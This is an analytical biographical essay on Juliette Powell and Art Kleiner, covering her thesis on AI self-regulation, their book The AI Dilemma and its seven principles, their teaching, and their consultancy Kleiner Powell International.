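She also told Florida that the Finnish government analysed the data to assess public needs and shape policy. That is a much bigger claim than the one about the bonus, and Florida gave no example of a resulting policy. If it were true, it would raise the question of whether shoppers understood that the state would use their data when they showed a card at the till.

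### The thesis

Powell titled her Columbia thesis "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". Self-regulation here means that companies set and enforce their own rules.

Published descriptions of the thesis give few details. Her friends write in the obituary that it drew on her consulting for Intel Labs and other multinational companies, and Powell's own website adds government institutions. Neither account covers her method, whom she interviewed or what she concluded. The title suggests that she saw some value in self-regulation but did not think it was enough, though many theses with balanced titles reach one-sided conclusions.

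Through her consulting work, Powell could ask people inside large technology companies how they make decisions about risk, which few undergraduates can do. But she also earned her living by advising such companies, which gave her a reason to believe that they could improve without being forced to. The descriptions don't show how far she allowed for this.

Art Kleiner, who later wrote a book with her based on the thesis, recalled on the memorial wall that he "immediately knew that there was a powerful book there". He calls the thesis a dissertation, which could mislead readers into thinking she had a doctorate.

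### When did her interest in ethics begin?

There are at least three answers. Powell's friends write that her engagement with technology and ethics "began in earnest in 2001", with the UN conference against racism. Stern Strategy Group, an agency for speakers and advisers, quoted her as saying "I've always been into responsible technology". The Columbia profile places the turning point during the time she was caring for her mother, who had cancer.

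Powell gave the most detailed account to Florida. She said she had stopped working to look after her mother and was following the news closely, including stories about data breaches and fake news. She was stunned to learn that a Google photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas, and decided to apply to Columbia to study the responsible use of data. The acceptance letter arrived on the day her mother died. Powell gave away their possessions and drove from Los Angeles to New York.

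Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. Florida, writing in 2018, placed all this "last year", but Google had apologised for the photo app in the summer of 2015. Powell's mother lived for two years after her diagnosis, so the story may have broken near the start of that period, or Powell may have read about it later, since reporters kept returning to it. If those two years ran from 2015 to 2017, Powell can't have stopped work completely for the whole time, because she published an article in the business magazine *Strategy+Business* in June 2016 and gave her TEDx talk the same year.

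We the Data was online by October 2012, several years before the photo app made the news. Powell wrote an article for it that December about people and machines "co-creating the future", and in 2015 she published another called "Radical Accountability". So her mother's illness cannot have started her interest in the ethics of data. It may well have turned her attention to race and AI in particular, and it is a believable reason for a successful consultant to go back to university.

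The case for 2001 is weaker. Powell's 1999 awards programme suggests that she may have cared about racism in the media by then, but her 2009 book has only two pages on privacy, and it would probably have had more if she had begun serious work on technology ethics in 2001. The work that can be dated fits a gradual change better, with personal data becoming a serious concern for her in about 2011 or 2012 and biased algorithms between 2015 and 2017.

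## How did she and Art Kleiner come to teach, consult and write about AI together?

Art Kleiner, Juliette Powell's co-author on *The AI Dilemma*, had known her for about six years when she finished her thesis on AI in 2020. From 2005 to 2020 he was editor-in-chief of strategy+business, a management magazine published by the consulting firm PwC, according to his *Bio*. He had learned editing at the Whole Earth Catalog, and he wrote *The Age of Heretics* (1996), a history of radical thinkers who tried to change how companies work. He has taught at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP) since 1987, according to *Art Kleiner*, a page from the speakers' agency BrightSight Speakers.

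Most public information about their partnership comes from Kleiner. He was there for all of it, but was also her close friend and still promotes their joint work. He does admit that they "fought viciously at times".

### A classroom visit and a magazine

Kleiner wrote on the Online Tribute memorial wall that he met Powell in about 2014, when Napier Collyns, the original subject of her first book, brought her to a class he was teaching on the future of technology and media. Collyns, a mutual friend, thought the two could work well together on the ethics of technology, according to iNFOnews.

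On Imaginize World, a podcast hosted by the writer Jane McConnell, Kleiner said he used to ask students in his NYU class on the future of media whether a world in which the following could happen would be better or worse than ours. A camera on a passing car photographs you leaving "the wrong place at the wrong time with the wrong person". One program recognises your face, another posts the picture where your family will see it, and your marriage ends. When he first asked, some time in the 2000s, nearly every student said better, because there would be no secrets. By 2014 or 2015, when most of the technology existed, they thought it much worse. This is one teacher's memory of class discussions, and he is vague about the dates, but Powell's views changed in a similar way over roughly the same years.

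She began writing for Kleiner's magazine, and he calls her "a critically important contributor". Their best-documented joint piece is *Jeremy Rifkin on How to Manage a Future of Abundance*, an interview published in strategy+business in late 2017. Rifkin, an economic theorist, thinks industrial revolutions happen when communication, energy and transport all change together. This time, he says, the cost of producing one more unit of many things is falling towards zero. That has already happened with music, since streaming a recorded song to another million people costs almost nothing. Rifkin expects energy and transport to follow, and co-operatives and free services like Wikipedia to take over part of the economy from conventional companies.

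The questions appear under the magazine's initials, so readers can't tell which were Powell's. A question about the downsides led to the subject of her thesis. Rifkin named data privacy and said it was "naive" to think that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter could carry on as they were without regulation.

Powell and Kleiner probably wrote at least one other article together, because BrandKnew's *Author Art Kleiner* has a different joint author note, which lists Powell as the founder of Turing AI.

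### What they taught

Powell joined the ITP faculty in 2021. By April 2023 she was teaching four courses, according to NYU Tisch's *The AI Dilemma, 7 Principles for Responsible Technology Book Preview Event* (2023). One of them, Design Skills for Responsible Media, drew on *The AI Dilemma* four months before it came out. She also taught Content Strategy. Two students from that class wrote on the memorial wall about how much she had encouraged them, but they said little about what the course covered.

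The class she shared with Kleiner was about scenario planning. People using this method separate what is almost certain from what is uncertain, work out several futures in which the open questions have different answers, and ask what they should do in each, rather than trying to predict the future. Collyns's consultancy, Global Business Network, had used the method with companies. One open question Kleiner gave McConnell as an example was whether European bans on some uses of AI would lead to a "cold war" between the European Union and countries that rejected them.

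Teams of students presented their futures at the end of term. The audience numbered in the hundreds, from bank leaders to software company employees, according to Success' *A Day in the Life of AI Consultant Juliette Powell* (2024), a magazine profile. Ann Graham, who had attended these presentations for many years, told the teachers that the two teams of December 2024 were the best she had seen. Kleiner wasn't sure he had taught them as well as he could. Powell thought the students had shown what the class was worth, and she challenged him to work out what he and she had done well and what they could do better next year. Graham doesn't describe the futures.

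Powell's teaching overlapped with her other work. When a student, La'Kay Hodge, asked her for a job after class, Powell gave her some consulting work, including a final edit of *The AI Dilemma* to check whether it had missed anything important, and then gave her the job.

### From the thesis to "The AI Dilemma"

In her thesis, Powell asked whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves on AI. Kleiner told McConnell that "the short answer was no", but that companies will in some ways have to regulate themselves because AI is too useful to stop.

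He also gave an example of what had worried her. Somebody in the industry was writing programs that searched social media and turned up hate speech and predatory behaviour towards minors. The client refused an offer to track this material because knowing about it would make the company legally liable. It wanted a system that would ensure it never heard about such things. The story is anonymous and second-hand, but it shows why self-regulation can fail even where nobody intends harm, since a company can't correct problems it has chosen not to know about.

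Kleiner was working on a series of books when Powell showed him her thesis, and hers was the only book the publisher wanted. She asked him to write it with her, and Berrett-Koehler published *The AI Dilemma* in August 2023.

The dilemma in the title is about regulation. Governments can regulate AI quickly and forcefully, or they can leave companies to find their own way, and Kleiner thinks neither is fully acceptable. The book's answer starts with four "logics", or ways of thinking about a decision, which he credits to Powell:

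- **Engineering.** Engineers are loyal to the quality of the work and to whoever pays for it, but not necessarily to the people it affects.
- **Business.** The company has to survive, grow and make a profit.
- **Government.** Officials are responsible for everyone in a territory and have the force of law.
- **Social justice.** Somebody has to look out for the people a system might hurt, especially the most vulnerable.

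Powell and Kleiner want all four represented when people decide what to build. They don't assume that government is the safe choice. One of their main examples is a Dutch government program that used predictive software to look for benefit fraud. By Kleiner's account, it picked out single parents, people with more than one job, and immigrants from Morocco and Turkey. The authorities forced 26,000 people to repay benefits, many lost their homes, and 1,500 children were separated from their parents.

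SupplyChainBrain lists the seven principles: be intentional about risk to humans, open the closed box, reclaim data rights for people, confront and question bias, hold stakeholders accountable, favour loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction. The "closed box" is a system whose workings outsiders cannot see, and "creative friction" is productive disagreement between people who think differently. According to Berrett-Koehler's *The AI Dilemma*, the first four principles concern AI systems and the last three concern the organisations that make them.

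Several of these go back to Powell's earlier work. Intentional risk probably comes from her thesis. She and Kleiner write that being intentional about risk means "not just focusing on it when it's convenient". The client with the social media programs refused to look at a risk to people once knowing about it became inconvenient.

Data rights and the main difficulty with them go back to We the Data. Kleiner imagines a platform on which people could keep some of their data private and open up the rest, with a drug company paying them a few cents for each use. He concedes that this may not be worth setting up for one or two transactions, but thinks it could make sense across all of them. Even so, at three cents a use, somebody would need almost 1,700 uses a year to make $50. He also wants the platform to make control easy, although he has just quoted Sheena Iyengar, a Columbia professor who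 told the authors that easy control is probably not real control. His solution is to have AI handle the technicalities, "if it were trustworthy", but making AI trustworthy is the problem the book is supposed to solve.

The principle on bias is more loosely connected to Powell's 2016 TEDx talk. Stern Strategy Group says the talk was about discovering her own biases, and Stern sold a later lecture in which she applied the same idea to AI. According to the book, bias in AI comes from both programmers and the material that AI learns from. Kleiner argues, more hopefully, that when software automates our prejudices, it at least brings them to our attention. That only works if somebody can inspect the software, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the second.

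Loosely coupled systems are more Kleiner's subject than Powell's. In a loosely coupled organisation, people can isolate a fault and fix it, whereas in a tightly coupled one the parts depend on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. In "Be Like Pixar, Not NASA", an article for Reason, Kleiner argued that AI is most dangerous inside a centralised, tightly coupled organisation but can also help an organisation to decentralise. This seems right about accidents, but it is in tension with the principle on accountability, since the more widely a company spreads its decisions, the harder it is to tell who made a bad one.

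The idea of creative friction seems to have come at least partly from Powell. On the memorial wall, Kleiner lists "Work with people who don't think the way you do" among the things she taught him. The idea also resembles a theme of his book *The Age of Heretics*. In RGP's *The Human Reckoning*, a 2026 interview, he describes the people in that book as insiders who saw something their institution refused to see, and stayed.

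### How people received the book

The warmest praise is in the endorsements on Penguin Random House's page for the book. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School wrote that readers would not find "wiser, more careful, more caring guides", and the author Douglas Rushkoff praised its "clear-eyed explanations". Kleiner lists both among the authors he has worked with, though their praise may still be sincere.

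There seems to have been little independent assessment. Digital Journal's *The AI dilemma* repeats the publisher's description almost word for word in most of its account of the principles, though it looks like a news article. SupplyChainBrain's article explains the principles with Kleiner's help and doesn't test them. Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Dilemma* introduces the authors' case neutrally, as a call for "systematic frameworks" to deal with the moral problems of AI.

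McConnell made the most direct challenge, although she liked the book and Kleiner had endorsed her own. She told him that more than twenty years of consulting for large organisations had left her sceptical that many of these good things could happen. She also doubted that any global system of rules could work, because countries always return to their own interests.

Kleiner partly agreed. He didn't expect universal rules on AI, but he pointed out that countries have agreed on a few things, such as chemical weapons, and that the European Union can apply its bans to any company that does business there. He also compared society to a motorway, where we notice the accidents and forget the drivers who stay in their lanes, partly because they fear getting caught and partly because they want the traffic to flow.

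It's a good image, but motorways have police, and drivers can see when somebody swerves. Kleiner knows that enforcement matters. When McConnell raised the idea of refusing to sell software to companies that do harm, Kleiner said that Salesforce already bans certain uses in its licence agreement, and that the real question is how it enforces the ban. He answered McConnell's main doubt mostly by saying that the alternative is too dire to accept, which is a reason to try but doesn't make success more likely.

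### Kleiner Powell International

Powell and Kleiner also consulted together through their New York firm, Kleiner Powell International (KPI). They almost certainly founded it before 2024, although iNFOnews reports that they did so "last year", meaning 2024, and the timeline on Online Tribute also lists KPI under that year. Kirkus called KPI an AI advisory firm in its review of *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and Success reports that the firm launched an AI advisory service in September 2023. An undated workshop biography, *Art Kleiner*, mentions KPI but gives a 2019 book as his most recent, so it predates *The AI Dilemma*. BrightSight Speakers says Kleiner has worked at KPI since 2021, which fits his memory of "four years of intensive teaching, writing, and consulting together" before Powell's death in 2025.

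Kleiner says that Powell founded the firm and asked to put his name first. Her website also calls her the founder, while Stern Strategy Group calls her a co-founder. Kleiner's account is the most credible because he credits her even though the firm's name suggests that he started it.

The early biography describes KPI as a "content strategy and media consultation firm", so AI advice was apparently a later addition. Kleiner Powell International's *AI Advisory* offers services to businesses and investment funds, including a method called the "calculus of intentional risk". The consultants consider five things:

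1. damage to the client's reputation if the worst happens and people are harmed
2. the commercial and social benefits if things go well
3. fines under new laws such as the EU's AI Act
4. the revenue the client would lose by not releasing the product
5. what it could gain from other products or approaches

They estimate how large and how likely each one is, then combine them into scenarios with a range of possible gains and losses.

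This is a practical way to get a board to discuss harm, but oddly, it counts benefits to society directly and harm to people only through the client's reputation and fines. It could therefore have reassured the client who didn't want to hear about hate speech. Suppose a product would do the public $50 million of harm, and there is a one in ten chance that anybody traces it to the company, which would then lose $50 million. The company's expected loss is only $5 million. If holding the product back would cost $8 million in sales, the company would do better, by this calculation, to release it.

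Powell's question to KPI's clients was a better safeguard: "What are you NOT willing to do to make money?" An answer sets a limit, whatever the expected profit. KPI also promises to consult all four logics, and a consultant who took that promise seriously would bring up the harm that the five factors leave out.

The Success profile describes her work with one client, a major technology company that the magazine doesn't name. She told the company to slow down and to add social scientists, lawyers and behavioural psychologists to its AI teams. She admitted that such teams take much longer to decide and that some people get frustrated, but thought they reached better answers for more people. The profile is flattering, and says a comparison of Powell to Elon Musk "isn't far off", but it doesn't report any results from her work with the company.

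No source outside the speaker biographies seems to name a client of KPI. Powell's website lists many organizations under "consulting services", including Microsoft, Reuters and the Red Cross, but the list seems to cover her whole career and doesn't explain what she did for each of them. It includes some organizations where she spoke or taught. A woman who helped speakers backstage remembers Powell giving a keynote at the Young Presidents' Organization's 2023 event in Las Vegas. According to Success, she moderated a panel at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, with its founder, Yoshua Bengio. New York University employed her as a teacher. Some of the others may well have been consulting clients.

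### The firm and Kleiner since 2025

The KPI name was still in use after Powell died. Stern Strategy Group calls KPI a content strategy firm on its page about Kleiner, last modified in July 2025, the month after her death, and RGP calls it "a content strategy and consulting firm" in its 2026 interview. Neither description mentions AI. This may mean that the advisory service depended on Powell, but both pages are about Kleiner, KPI's principal and editor-in-chief, so the descriptions may cover only his side of the business.

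Kleiner is still working on AI. He told RGP that people should trust an AI system on much the same conditions as they trust each other. It should be able to explain its conclusions, be accurate or warn them when it isn't, and have safeguards that work. A specific person should answer for the results, and anyone affected should be able to contest them and reach somebody who can change them. Most of these conditions are in the seven principles, but the last one, which the Dutch parents needed, is more concrete than "hold stakeholders accountable".

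He and Joe Ziska, who studies how technologies develop, are also researching what Kleiner calls cycles of truth. They propose that whenever a means of communication goes from scarce to abundant, as printing and broadcasting did, societies lose their shared ability to tell truth from noise for a while and then rebuild it. Kleiner thinks AI has started another such period.

Kleiner is "not too concerned" about AI taking over the world, because he expects enough people to use it for their own purposes to keep the world "reasonably chaotic". His argument is brief for such a large conclusion, and Bengio is much more worried. Kleiner also said that the techniques he taught in spring 2026 for using language models were already obsolete.
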